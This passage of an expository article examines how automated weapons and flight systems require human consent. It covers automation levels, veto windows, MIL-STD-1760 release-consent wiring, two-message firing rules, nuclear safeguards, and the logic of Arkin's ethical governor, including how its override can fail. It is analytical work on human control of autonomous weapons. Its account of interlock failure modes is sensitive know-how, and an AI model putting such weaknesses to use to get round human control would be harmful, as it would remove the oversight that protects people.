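# Human consent as a criterion in the automated decisions of weapons and flight systems

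## What it means for a machine to require consent

Armed forces and aircraft makers use machines that choose some of their own actions. A warship's defence system can track an incoming missile and fire at it. A computer in a combat aircraft can pull the aircraft up when the ground is close and the pilot has ignored a warning. Someone has to decide what part a person plays in each machine's actions. Some systems propose an action and wait for a person to agree. Others go ahead unless a person objects in time, and a few act without involving a person. Manuals use the terms authorisation, approval or release. The general term is consent, which means a person's agreement to an action, given to the system that will carry it out.

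### One aircraft, three rules

An automated decision is a rule that takes inputs and returns an action. A thermostat's rule takes the room temperature and a setting, and returns "heat on" or "heat off". A weapon's rule takes more inputs (camera images, radar returns, a description of what counts as a target) but has the same form. To make the rule require consent, an engineer adds an input, c, which records a person's answer so far (yes, no, or no answer yet). Whether the rule actually requires consent then depends on the action it returns for each value of c.

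Suppose an uncrewed aircraft carrying a missile is patrolling a road. Its software has matched a vehicle to its description of a mobile rocket launcher closely enough to pass the threshold the designers set.

Under the first rule, called management by consent, the aircraft fires if the match is good and c is yes. The condition on c is a consent gate, which blocks the shot unless consent is present, however strong the match. Under the second rule, called management by exception, the aircraft announces that it will fire, waits for a fixed time called the veto window, and fires unless c has become no. Under the third rule, which does not contain c, the aircraft fires if the match is good.

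| Operator's answer | Needs a yes | Waits for a no | Never asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | fires | fires | fires |
| No | holds | holds | fires |
| Nothing | holds | fires | fires |

The first two rules differ only in the bottom row. They would produce the same strikes if the operator always answered in time, so a designer choosing between them is mostly deciding what should happen when nobody answers. Silence can result from a jammed radio link, an operator busy with a second aircraft, or an operator still studying the picture. In all these cases the first rule leaves the vehicle standing, and its rockets may kill people if it really is a launcher. The second rule leads to a strike, which kills the driver if the vehicle is a water tanker.

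Even the rule that never asks may rest on an earlier human decision, since somebody launched the aircraft and picked the road.

### Levels of automation and the "loop"

The standard ordering of such rules comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Most later writers use a condensed version that Sheridan published in 1992, which Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. The next three correspond to the patrol aircraft's rules:

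- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts.
- Level 7: the computer acts, and then must inform the person.

Above that, the computer informs the person only if asked (level 8) or if it decides to (level 9), and at level 10 it ignores the person.

According to Inagaki, the person keeps final authority up to level 5, and designs from level 6 on break the principle that a human should always have it. Level 6 breaks the principle even though a person can still stop everything, because the aircraft can fire without anyone having decided that it should, as the bottom row of the table shows.

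A single system may offer several levels of automation. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, has a manual mode, a mode in which an operator only has to press the fire button, and a fully automated mode for attacks that leave an operator too little time. Levels can also differ between functions within a system. Inagaki, following Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, distinguishes four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each with its own level. The patrol aircraft under the first rule requires consent only before it carries out a decision. Its software found the vehicle and classed it as a launcher without anyone's agreement, so the operator must either trust the classification or check it in the time available.

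Public debate about weapons mostly uses the vocabulary of the "loop" instead. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the definitions that the campaign group Human Rights Watch gave in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop can do both without human input. These categories correspond roughly to level 5, level 6, and levels 7 and above.

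The middle term fits worst. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), the second being Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describe the operator on the loop as someone with the power to intervene and terminate engagements. That covers an operator who can cancel a shot before it leaves. It also seems to cover one who learns of the first shot afterwards and can only prevent the second, which is level 7 with a stop button. For the people in the first vehicle these are very different arrangements. (US policy groups the cases in yet another way, and counts human-supervised weapons among the autonomous ones.)

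DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to abandon the concept of the loop, partly because a person's place in it depends on which process the loop describes. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, illustrates the same point with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. The pilot finds a radar track, judges it hostile and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and steers itself to the target.

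The definitions also disagree with one another. On the Dstl card, "in the loop" requires human input at every stage. The patrol aircraft fails that test under all three rules, although the first rule easily passes the Human Rights Watch test. Claims about consent are also open to different readings unless they name the action. "The pilot consented" is incomplete until it specifies which targets, in what place, for how long and on what conditions, which together make up the scope of the consent.

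### The time it takes to ask

A machine can wait for consent only where there is time to get it. The person has to notice the request, understand it and answer, and the answer has to travel back. If harm will come in H seconds, asking is possible only if

H > notice + understand + answer + transmit.

If the action itself takes time to work, that time comes off H first.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the launcher will be ready to fire on a village in 40 seconds and that the aircraft's missile needs 15 seconds to reach the launcher. That leaves 25 seconds to ask the operator for consent and get an answer. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to study the image and 2 to answer, and the link takes 1. The total is 18 seconds, which leaves 7 to spare. If a hill hides the launcher for ten seconds longer, only 15 seconds remain, and the answer would arrive too late.

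Under the first rule, the aircraft then holds fire and the village is hit. The second rule has the same problem, because the operator must go through the same steps to make a considered objection as to give considered consent. She needs 18 seconds, but the aircraft can give her at most 15, so she can only object on a hunch or let the time run out. When the veto window is too short for the operator to form a judgement, the second rule is nearly the same as the third.

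*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reports how long pilots in a simulator took to respond to ACAS Xu, a system that warns the remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft about other traffic. They took 17 seconds on average to respond to early guidance to keep well clear, including the time to coordinate with air traffic control. They responded to urgent advisories to avoid a collision in about 2.8 seconds on average, but individual responses ranged from under 1 second to more than 10. The system's designers expect a response to a first urgent advisory within 5 seconds, so the average is well within the limit, but the slowest responses took more than twice as long as allowed. A machine designed by putting the average into the inequality will therefore regularly run out of time. The designer needs to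 use a slow response time instead, and somebody has to decide how many even slower responses are tolerable.

The time available for a human decision and the time the human needs can both vary. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues split the remote pilot's task into detecting a threat, determining a manoeuvre and executing it. Detection comes late if the other aircraft changes altitude at the last minute or the sensors have a short range. Acting very early can also cause problems, since air traffic controllers may find early manoeuvres disruptive. In the study's simulation, pilots with more informative displays responded faster.

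Who should decide can change even within a single event. When an engine fails during a take-off run, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1 and continue if it has reached V1. The pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this choice that allowed for false alarms, hesitant pilots and the consequences of wrong or late decisions. He proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, it depends on the situation. He also considered a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", so that the pilot has less to interpret. In a later experiment by Inagaki, Takae and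 Moray, this display alone led to less accurate decisions than shifting authority between the pilot and the computer.

For weapons, some critics think the "understand" term is far too small. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey, writing as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, calls for enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack may hit. He adapts the levels of automation to weapons, and all three of the patrol aircraft's rules fail his test. He rejects the rule under which the aircraft never asks a person, the rule with a short veto, and the rule that a person approves a single target proposed by the computer. He rejects the last because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without looking for contrary evidence. He could accept a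 person choosing among several suggested targets, given time to deliberate. Evidence about how operators behave could weaken his case against single-target approval, but his case against the short veto needs little more than the arithmetic above.

### Whose consent it is

In ordinary life, consent usually comes from the person whom the action affects, as when a patient agrees to an operation. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) tries to bring this idea into the design of software agents. He notes that consent is the difference between borrowing and stealing. By consenting, the owner gives up an objection that she was entitled to make. Singh argues that, ideally, anyone whom an action may harm should consent to it. For example, when an app shares a group photograph, the friends in the picture should have a say as well as the user.

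Nobody asks the people in the vehicle on the road, and they would refuse. The operator's approval therefore differs from the owner's, because the operator has no power to waive another person's objection to being killed. It does ensure that a human with the authority to decide approves the software's match before the missile is fired. Any justification for the strike has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the law of armed conflict. Airline passengers are an intermediate case. They have agreed to fly, but nobody consults them about a sudden climb, and the pilot accepts it for them. The pilot shares the risk, which a remote operator does not.

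### When a yes counts

Medicine has the most settled account of valid consent. *What does "informed consent" mean?*, another card made with Dstl, lists four conditions from bioethics: the person must have the capacity to decide, have the relevant information, understand it, and choose voluntarily. The card applies them to service members whom the military asks to work alongside a machine or accept bodily augmentation, and who, like patients, are the people affected. The conditions are still useful for assessing an operator's authorisation of a strike, though some are harder to apply. A doctor can test understanding by asking the patient to repeat the explanation, but an operator with 18 seconds of work to do in a 25-second window has little time for that.

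Singh gives a longer list of criteria, drawn up for computing. He starts by observing that consent is both a mental act and a communication. The input c records only the communication, so an operator who hits the wrong key can send a yes without consenting. The table below applies his nine criteria to an operator's authorisation of a strike.

| Criterion | What it demands | Can an operator's authorisation meet it? |
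| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Others can observe the consent | Yes, as a signal or a logged message |
| Free will | Nobody coerces the person | In part; service members act under orders |
| Truth | The person's beliefs are true and complete | Only as far as the sensors and the display are right |
| Capacity | The person is mentally fit | Usually |
| Cognition | The person believes and intends that this is consent | Yes, if the control makes its effect plain |
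| Attention | The person is using their mental faculties | Doubtful under time pressure |
| Statutes | The person meets the legal criteria | Yes, if rules fix who may authorise |
| Power | The recipient of the consent does not dominate the person | Yes on paper, since the recipient is a machine |
| Honesty | The recipient does not mislead the person | A machine need not intend to deceive for its display to mislead |

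Applying the power criterion only to the machine, which has no rank, overlooks the commander who wants the strike. According to the card on informed consent, service members can feel pressed to please a commander or their fellows. Attention is probably the weakest point. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement by the US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Such an approval sets c to yes and opens the gate, but the operator has given almost no meaningful consent.

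A machine can confirm without help that a signal arrived, and perhaps that it came from someone with the right credentials. In a plain-language summary of his paper, Singh concedes that software cannot judge some of the other criteria from sensor data or a direct question, and that evaluating them would take an extensive dialogue with the person. That dialogue would use up part of the same 25 seconds.

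## Consent as a signal: switches, interlocks and two-person rules

Engineers who design weapon controls can make it very unlikely that a weapon will respond to a stray voltage, a garbled message or a broken wire as if it were permission to fire, but they cannot make the operator attentive or well informed.

### From the button to the store

On a modern combat aircraft, the pilot's release button sends a signal to a computer in the stores management system. This system controls the aircraft's stores, which are the bombs, missiles and other items it carries to release. The U.S. Air Force's *Design Principles and Practices for Implementation of MIL-STD-1760 in Aircraft and Stores* (1987), written by the contractor LTV, describes a typical layout. A central processor takes the crew's inputs and sends commands to electronic units near the points where the stores hang. Each unit connects to a socket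 on the aircraft, and a cable runs from the socket to the store.

Different stores used to need different connections, which made it expensive to fit a new weapon to an old aircraft. The US military wrote MIL-STD-1760 to give stores a common plug. The plug carries power, video, a digital data bus for messages between the aircraft and its stores, and a separate wire for release consent. Commands such as "arm" and "launch" travel on the bus. The release consent wire carries only a steady voltage, which is either on or off.

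Software composes the bus messages, and software can go wrong. A store might misread a harmless message as a dangerous one, or accept a command meant for its neighbour. (The report lists both errors in discussing commands to jettison a store, which means to drop it unarmed.) A plain voltage on its own wire is immune to most such faults. The store therefore acts on a dangerous command only if

valid command on the bus AND release consent present.

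This is a consent gate, with a wire supplying the value of c.

The report uses missile arming as an example. The aircraft sends an "arming enable" command over the bus while release consent is on. The missile's electronics check that the command contains no errors, that consent is on and that the other subsystems are working, and then unlock an acceleration sensor. The warhead is still safe, because a basic rule of store design forbids a live warhead on the aircraft. The mechanism completes the explosive chain only after launch, when the missile has accelerated for a set time.

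### A permission and not a trigger

When the release consent voltage appears, the store may only enter a state in which it will accept safety-critical commands. Release consent "is not a firing signal", according to the U.S. Air Force's 1987 report. Designers may not use the wire to set off an explosive device directly, because consent has to be reversible.

The signal's name partly reflects its original use as a safety interlock on the release of certain stores. Engineers later extended it to any safety-critical command on the bus. According to the report, it should guard firing a missile from a rail, ejecting a bomb from a rack that carries several, and starting a thermal battery, which limits the store's remaining life. The report also suggests using it to guard any radio or laser emission that could make the aircraft easier to detect.

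MIL-STD-1760 leaves the makers of each aircraft and store to agree on which commands are safety-critical, and a store need not use release consent at all. The standard also does not cover the cockpit controls. In theory the aircraft may switch on the release consent signal at any time, so software in a compliant aircraft could do it without anyone pressing a button. The store receives the aircraft's consent, and whether that reflects a pilot's consent depends on how the aircraft's designers connected the button.

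Release consent can control whether an ordinary bomb arms or starts its battery, but it cannot stop the bomb from falling. A missile on a rail must receive and accept a command before it fires its own motor, whereas a bomb hangs from hooks that the aircraft can open through the rack's own wiring, without involving the bomb's electronics. Emergency jettison generally works this way, and neither its power nor its command passes through the standard plug.

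### Why a missing signal means no

A store treats 15 volts or more on the wire as consent and 1.5 volts or less as its absence. The aircraft may withhold consent by grounding the wire or leaving it unconnected. An unconnected wire can pick up stray voltage, so the report calls for a resistor in stores with solid-state inputs to pull the wire down to nearly zero. A cut cable, a corroded contact or a dead power supply then has the same effect on the store as a deliberate refusal. The bottom row of the earlier table, where the operator gives no answer, therefore has the same result as the row above it.

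The opposite fault is more dangerous. If worn insulation lets the aircraft's 28-volt supply touch the consent wire, the store receives a consent signal that nobody sent, and the resistor cannot prevent it. The store would still need a valid command over the bus to act. The standard also requires electrical isolation between the places where stores hang, so that a short circuit at one does not switch on consent at the others.

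The interlock, another wire in the same plug, forms a loop through the store that lets the aircraft check whether the plug is connected. If the loop breaks, the store may have gone, or a wire may have snapped while a live weapon still hangs there. Some older designs used a similar signal in ways that could become unsafe under certain combinations of events. MIL-STD-1760 therefore warns designers never to rely on the interlock alone where a false "disconnected" could cause harm. Because a missing signal is weak evidence, designers should make the system assume whatever would do the least harm if wrong.

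Each computer added between the pilot and the weapon is another place where a false consent signal can arise. The U.S. Air Force's *System Performance Specification* (1998) for the BRU-57/A bomb rack and its Navy counterpart, the BRU-55/A, describes a rack that carries two 1,000-pound-class weapons on a single aircraft attachment point. The rack has its own processor, which relays commands and passes consent to whichever weapon the aircraft selects. The specification requires a hardware interlock between the consent signal the rack receives and the one it sends. A software fault in the rack could then stop the aircraft's consent from reaching the weapon, but could not generate consent that the aircraft had not given. If the rack detects an error in a message from the aircraft, it must block every safety-critical function.

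### Holding the button while the computer picks the moment

The pilot decides whether to drop a bomb, but a computer can usually time the release better. If the aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, pressing the button a fifth of a second early or late moves the point of impact by 50 metres.

Combat aircraft therefore offer a mode that separates the two decisions. The pilot marks the target, follows a steering cue and holds the release button down. The computer keeps predicting where a bomb would land if released now, and releases the bomb when the prediction matches the target. If the pilot lets go of the button before that moment, the bomb stays on the aircraft. In the notation of the previous section, c is yes while the button is down, and the computer may release the bomb at any instant in that period.

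In management by exception, too, the machine performs the final act and a person can stop it, but here the person must keep consenting by holding down the button. If the pilot faints, or breaks off the attack to dodge a missile, their finger comes off the button and the consent ends. With a veto button, the machine would proceed if the pilot were incapacitated and could not press it.

However, the pilot cannot always withdraw consent at the last instant. Under MIL-STD-1760, the consent voltage must be on at least 20 milliseconds before a safety-critical command, and it must go off at least 20 milliseconds before the store is required to refuse one. On an aircraft whose button controls the consent wire, a pilot who lets go in the last hundredth of a second may be too late. Human reaction time matters much more in practice. A pilot who sees a bus enter the target area half a second before release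 will probably still be holding the button when the bomb drops.

### Two messages for an aircraft without a crew

The operator of an uncrewed aircraft fires its weapons by radio link. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) includes a design rule that firing a weapon "shall require a minimum of two independent and unique validated messages", which must arrive in the right order and result from separate actions. One message arms the weapon and the other fires it, so that no single failure can do both.

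The guide does not allow a vehicle to fire because it has received an arm command, since the second step would then depend on the first. Nor may a vehicle that has already selected a target treat an arm command as the order to fire, since the steps would be out of sequence. The guide also suggests that commands should expire. In one example, an uncrewed aircraft loses its radio link when its weapons have power and an order to fire is outstanding. It turns for home, as its lost-link instructions require, and the link comes back on the way. Unless the order has a time limit or the designers have specified what state the weapons return to, nobody can be sure whether the aircraft will fire.

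The rule was new when the guide appeared. A review of more than 115 policies, standards and other documents found that neither the department nor the individual services already had such a rule.

A single operator may send both messages, and the "authorized entity" that sends them may be a machine, so the rule does not require two people, or even one. One of the guide's examples is a Navy weapons system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL. Once the mode is on, the system finds aircraft, determines which are threats, assigns weapons and manages the engagement with no human input. It is unclear what the two separate actions are in that case, unless switching on the mode counts as one of them.

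The wording about origin is also ambiguous. "Both messages should not originate within" the launching vehicle could mean that neither message may come from the vehicle, or that at least one must come from outside it. The guide's examples support the second, weaker reading. In one, an onboard satellite-navigation device blocks arming until the aircraft is inside a permitted area, and the fire command comes from elsewhere.

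The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) updated the earlier guide and changed the status of the rule.

| | 2007 guide | 2021 guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place of the two-message rule | A design precept of its own | A detail under a precept against unintended firing |
| Strength | "shall" | "should" |
| Sender | An "authorized entity", human or machine | A "controller entity", human or software |
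| Separate precept on consent to fire | None | Human consent, or a control entity's consent under criteria that an operator set or verified |

The new precept on consent matters more than the change from "shall" to "should", because the 2007 document was already only guidance and used "shall" to mark stronger concern. The precept begins "Weapons should only be fired or released with human consent" and then gives the alternative in the bottom row of the table. The guide describes human command as preferable to autonomous control of weapon release, but software can satisfy the precept if a person has first fixed or checked the conditions, such as a location or a time.

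Other passages are stricter, and one advises that AI should not control the engaging and firing functions. The two positions are compatible if the consenting software is conventional code that engineers can fully test. The guide recommends such code for what it calls deterministic checkpoints, where a person or software reviews the system's planned action and either approves it or intervenes. When software gives the approval, the only human consent is what the operator gave when setting the criteria.

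The person who consents to a shot can now be in a different aircraft from the weapon, as a test in December 2025 showed. Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft, to shoot down a target drone with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. By Boeing's account, a crewed F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and shared the data. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, had taken charge of the MQ-28 after take-off, and the authorisation to engage came from the E-7A. The shot was therefore an example of management by consent. But the E-7A carried neither the missile nor the sensor that was tracking the target, so the value of the consent depended on the data links as well as on the operator.

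### How much a second channel helps

Suppose that a weapon needs a yes on two channels, and that each channel produces a false yes once in 10,000 missions. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both do so in the same mission is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of the faults in a channel hit both channels at once. Such a fault occurs once in a million missions, and it defeats the whole arrangement alone. Writing p for the chance of a false yes on one channel and b for the share of faults that are common to both, the total is

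bp + ((1 − b)p)².

With p = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is about 1 in 100 million. Common faults therefore make up nearly all the risk, which is about a hundred times the result of simple multiplication. A fleet that flew 10,000 missions a year could expect a double false yes about once a century, rather than the once in 10,000 years that simple multiplication implies.

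Since the first term dominates, some obvious improvements achieve less than a designer might hope.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false yes on every channel |
| --- | --- |
| Two channels, no common faults | 1 in 100 million |
| Two channels, 1% common faults | about 1 in a million |
| As above, with a third channel that the common faults also hit | about 1 in a million |
| Two channels, 1% common faults, each channel ten times more reliable | about 1 in 10 million |
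| Two channels, 0.1% common faults | about 1 in 9 million |

The third channel adds almost nothing. Making every component ten times more reliable helps about as much as cutting the share of common faults to a tenth, which may only require a separate power supply or a different processor. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide has a precept on minimising single-point and common-cause failures, and suggests that the command to abort a mission may need its own pathway for the same reason. If one processor both composes the launch command and switches on the voltage in the release consent wire, a bug in that processor is also a common fault, however well the wiring separates the two signals.

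Requiring two messages in a set order, and having the first expire, makes unrelated faults less likely to pass as consent. If a mission lasts ten hours and an arm message expires after one minute, two false messages at random times will fall in the right order and less than a minute apart in only about one case in 600. These requirements give little protection against a single fault that sends both messages together.

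Requiring two channels also makes a weapon more likely to fail when its operator has consented. If each channel loses a real consent signal once in 1,000 missions, a weapon that needs both will fail to respond about twice in 1,000. This hardly matters for a bomb on a practice flight, but it might for a missile meant to stop an attack on a ship.

None of these figures covers an operator who is mistaken. An operator who mistakes a water tanker for a rocket launcher will send the arm message and then the fire message, and both will be genuine. A second message from the same person is good evidence that the first wasn't accidental, but not that the vehicle is a launcher.

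### Nuclear weapons: switches, codes and a second person

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for a consent gate because the states that own them cannot tolerate either a weapon that works without proper authority or one that fails when properly authorized. Designers and commanders combine several safeguards.

In principle, a nuclear consent switch works like the release consent wire, except that a person must set it. It is separate from the ordinary release controls, usually under a guard, and the aircraft's systems will not prepare or release the weapon unless it has been set. On some aircraft, a crew member other than the pilot has to set it, so the pilot cannot prepare or release the weapon alone.

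A coded lock, which the US military calls a permissive action link, keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Higher authority sends the code only with the order, so the crew cannot use the weapon on their own initiative even if they all agree. The code shows that the message came from someone who had it, whereas the switch shows only that somebody near the weapon acted. It cannot show that the sender was entitled to have it, because the lock also accepts a stolen code.

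Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone, and each of the two must know enough to recognise a wrong action by the other. The best-known form is the missile launch centre with two keys, set too far apart for one officer to turn both. (The roboticist Ronald Arkin borrowed the two-key idea for overriding a robot's refusal to fire.)

The same caution applies to details that have little to do with the decision to fire. Each store on a data bus has an address, a number used to identify the messages meant for it. MIL-STD-1760 lets aircraft designers set this number with fixed wiring or a programmable circuit. According to the U.S. Air Force's 1987 report, aircraft positions certified for nuclear stores may have to avoid the programmable circuit.

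The calculation for common faults applies to people too, although nobody can reliably estimate b for two officers. A second person is a strong safeguard against a rogue colleague or a slip, because both people would have to go wrong separately. It is a much weaker safeguard against a false order that looks authentic, because both officers receive the same message and have trained to respond to it in the same way. In an example from the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, a control entity asks permission to fire on a group it has mistaken for the enemy. The commander recognises the group as friendly and refuses. The commander would probably have approved the request if he or she had been relying on the same display with the same wrong label.

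## Consent as a condition in the decision rule

Consent is harder to trace in software that chooses targets than in a wire that carries only release consent, which an engineer can test with a meter. The program may use the person's answer once at the start of a mission, before every shot, or only when the person objects, and one wrong line of code can leave the answer with no effect. Two research groups have published designs detailed enough to trace the answer to the weapon.

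### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the ethical governor for robots that choose their own targets. It is a layer of software between the program that proposes actions and the machinery that carries them out, and it blocks any lethal action that fails its tests. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The 2009 prototype ran in a simulator, on an imaginary uncrewed aircraft. In outline, its rule is:

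```
while a commander has authorised lethal force
      and military necessity exists
      and someone has assumed responsibility:
    if the target's identity is certain enough:
        if no prohibition applies:
            if at least one obligation applies:
                find the least harmful effective attack
                engage
```

Human consent appears only at the top of the decision rule. The people in charge authorise the mission and accept responsibility before the aircraft takes off. The program checks both conditions on every pass through the loop, but it never prompts anyone, so consent given before takeoff also covers targets that appear hours later.

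For the identity test, perception software classifies each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, and estimates how certain the classification is. The governor compares this estimate with a threshold that planners set before the mission. Arkin assumed that sensors would one day produce reliable estimates in battle. If the estimates are wrong, the later tests rely on a wrong result from the identity test.

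Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when troops may use force. One prohibition is enough to block an attack. In a simulated mission, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral inside the zone where the aircraft could fire. The control program proposed an attack. The governor classed the cemetery as protected cultural property, blocked the shot and reported the reason. (The scenario copies an event of 2006, when US forces decided not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.)

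The obligation test lets the robot attack only if its orders require it to, for example by telling it to engage enemy convoys. Arkin considered permission too weak a reason to kill. A single obligation satisfies the test, so an unlawful attack could pass every test if somebody worded an obligation too broadly or forgot a prohibition.

In the last step before firing, the program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage. If the damage is still too high for a target of that priority, it tries a less effective weapon. In a second simulated mission, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. Using invented figures for each weapon's effects, the program selected a 500-pound bomb and a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. In a real mission, an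 operator would have accepted, before take-off, the order to engage convoys, but nobody would have been asked about the taxi.

Testing consent only at the start of each pass through the loop also leaves a gap in time. If engineers implemented the rule literally and a commander withdrew the authorisation while the program was searching for a release point, that pass would still end in an attack. Testing the authorisation again just before the word "engage" would close most of the gap.

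### Signing for a mission

A separate program, the responsibility advisor, collects the authorisation. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe five steps that an operator completes before the robot leaves.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the program checks them against a server.
2. The operator picks a mission from a library that a commander has already screened.
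3. The program shows each obligation to use force in plain language, one at a time, with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept each before seeing the next.
4. The program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor. This procedure produces much better evidence of consent than a button press. It records who agreed and to which rules, and an operator is unlikely to type their name under a statement of responsibility by accident. But the operator agrees to the rules before any targets have appeared. The rules also interact. In the cemetery mission, the operator reads on one screen that the robot must fire on gatherings of enemy soldiers and on another that it may not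 fire near cultural property, and has to work out what the two rules mean together.

In the fourth step, an operator who trained two years ago sees only the prohibitions that have changed since then, so the step relies on the operator remembering the rest.

To test the advisor, Arkin and colleagues had an experimenter play a naive user who logged in and tried to start two missions. One was the cemetery mission. The other came from a video in which a US Apache helicopter crew fired on three men planting a bomb, then followed an instruction to kill the one they had only wounded. In both cases, the advisor displayed the correct rules, including the duties owed to prisoners. The test checked whether the software retrieved the right rules, but with the experimenter as the only user, it could not show whether a real operator would read the screens or ever decline a mission because of them. The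 group planned further experiments to compare the decisions of users with and without the advisor.

Under the design, the people who write the constraints and those who translate them into code are also asked to accept responsibility for their part. Whether a signature can settle who is responsible for a wrongful death is disputed.

### One override, two meanings

Once the robot is on its mission, the operator can also use an override to reverse the governor's result, which is stored in a variable called permission to fire. Arkin and colleagues set out the four combinations of permission and override.

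| Row | Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| 2 | Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| 3 | Fire | No | Can fire |
| 4 | Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

The logical function is exclusive or (XOR), which gives "fire" when exactly one of the two inputs is on. With g for the governor's setting and o for the override,

fire = g XOR o.

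In the third row, the system fires when the operator has said nothing, and the only consent was given before the mission. For the individual shot, this is management by exception, which some military writers call command by negation.

Rows 2 and 4 have a different problem. The override means "fire" in one and "stop" in the other, depending on the governor's setting. Suppose the aircraft is about to attack a truck when the operator notices children beside it and sends the override. Row 4 applies, so the weapon cannot fire. Then the truck passes behind some trees, the certainty of the match drops below the threshold, and the governor's setting changes to "do not fire". If the override is still on, row 2 now applies and the weapon can fire, even though the operator has tried to stop the attack and the governor would also block it.

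A fault in the override signal would be just as bad. If the signal were stuck on, the governor would block every attack that passed its tests and permit every attack that failed them.

The paper reduces these dangers by giving the two cases different procedures. To make the robot fire against the governor's setting, two people must enter coded authorisations, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. This is a stricter version of the two-message rule in the Department of Defense's 2007 safety guide, which allowed one person to send both. The screen lists each rule the attack would break, and the operator must tick off every one. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. To stop the robot, a single operator needs only one action at the console and does not have to explain it first.

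An operator who presses the override by mistake while the setting is "do not fire" therefore gets a list of violations instead of a shot. But the procedures protect against the outcome in the truck example only if the software records which procedure the operator used, and a single override variable cannot hold that information. One passage in the paper instead describes the stop as setting permission to fire directly to false. That would avoid the reversal, but the governor recalculates its result each time the robot proposes an attack, so the stop would have to remain in force until somebody lifted it.

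A designer could avoid the whole difficulty by giving consent and the stop a signal each:

fire = g AND c AND NOT s,

where c is the operator's yes to this attack and s is a stop. Under this rule, withdrawing a yes can never cause a shot, and neither can sending a stop. The exclusive-or rule gives no such guarantee, because a change in either input can turn "hold" into "fire".

| Situation | Exclusive-or rule | AND rule with a separate stop |
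| --- | --- | --- |
| The governor permits the attack and the operator is silent | Can fire | Holds |
| The operator stops an attack, then the governor's setting changes to "do not fire" | Can fire | Holds |
| The override or consent signal sticks on | Can fire only when the governor forbids it | Can fire whenever the governor permits it |
| The governor wrongly forbids an attack | Two people can force it | Nobody can force it |

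The last row shows a drawback of the AND rule. Arkin and colleagues wanted to allow a way to bypass the governor because the political philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have to override the laws of war and bear the guilt. They thought only humans should have that power. When a human used it, the robot would stop counting as autonomous and become an extension of the soldier, who would take full responsibility.

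They were not firmly attached to the idea, though. The same paper advises against using the override to fire and suggests that designers might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could err only by holding fire. Removing it leaves

fire = g AND NOT s,

which still fires when the operator is silent. Only the c makes the rule a consent gate. Including it means that the robot will sometimes hold when it should have fired, especially against targets that leave less time than the operator needs to answer.

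### Missions with three exits

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, came to the problem through uncrewed submarines. The first, Phoenix, went to sea in the 1990s with a program that reasoned from rules and facts to decide what to do next. The program worked, but the researchers concluded that they could not, in general, prove that such a program would carry out a given mission correctly. Its successor, Aries, used a simpler logic with a limited number of states, and the group proved its missions correct by trying every possible outcome (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*).

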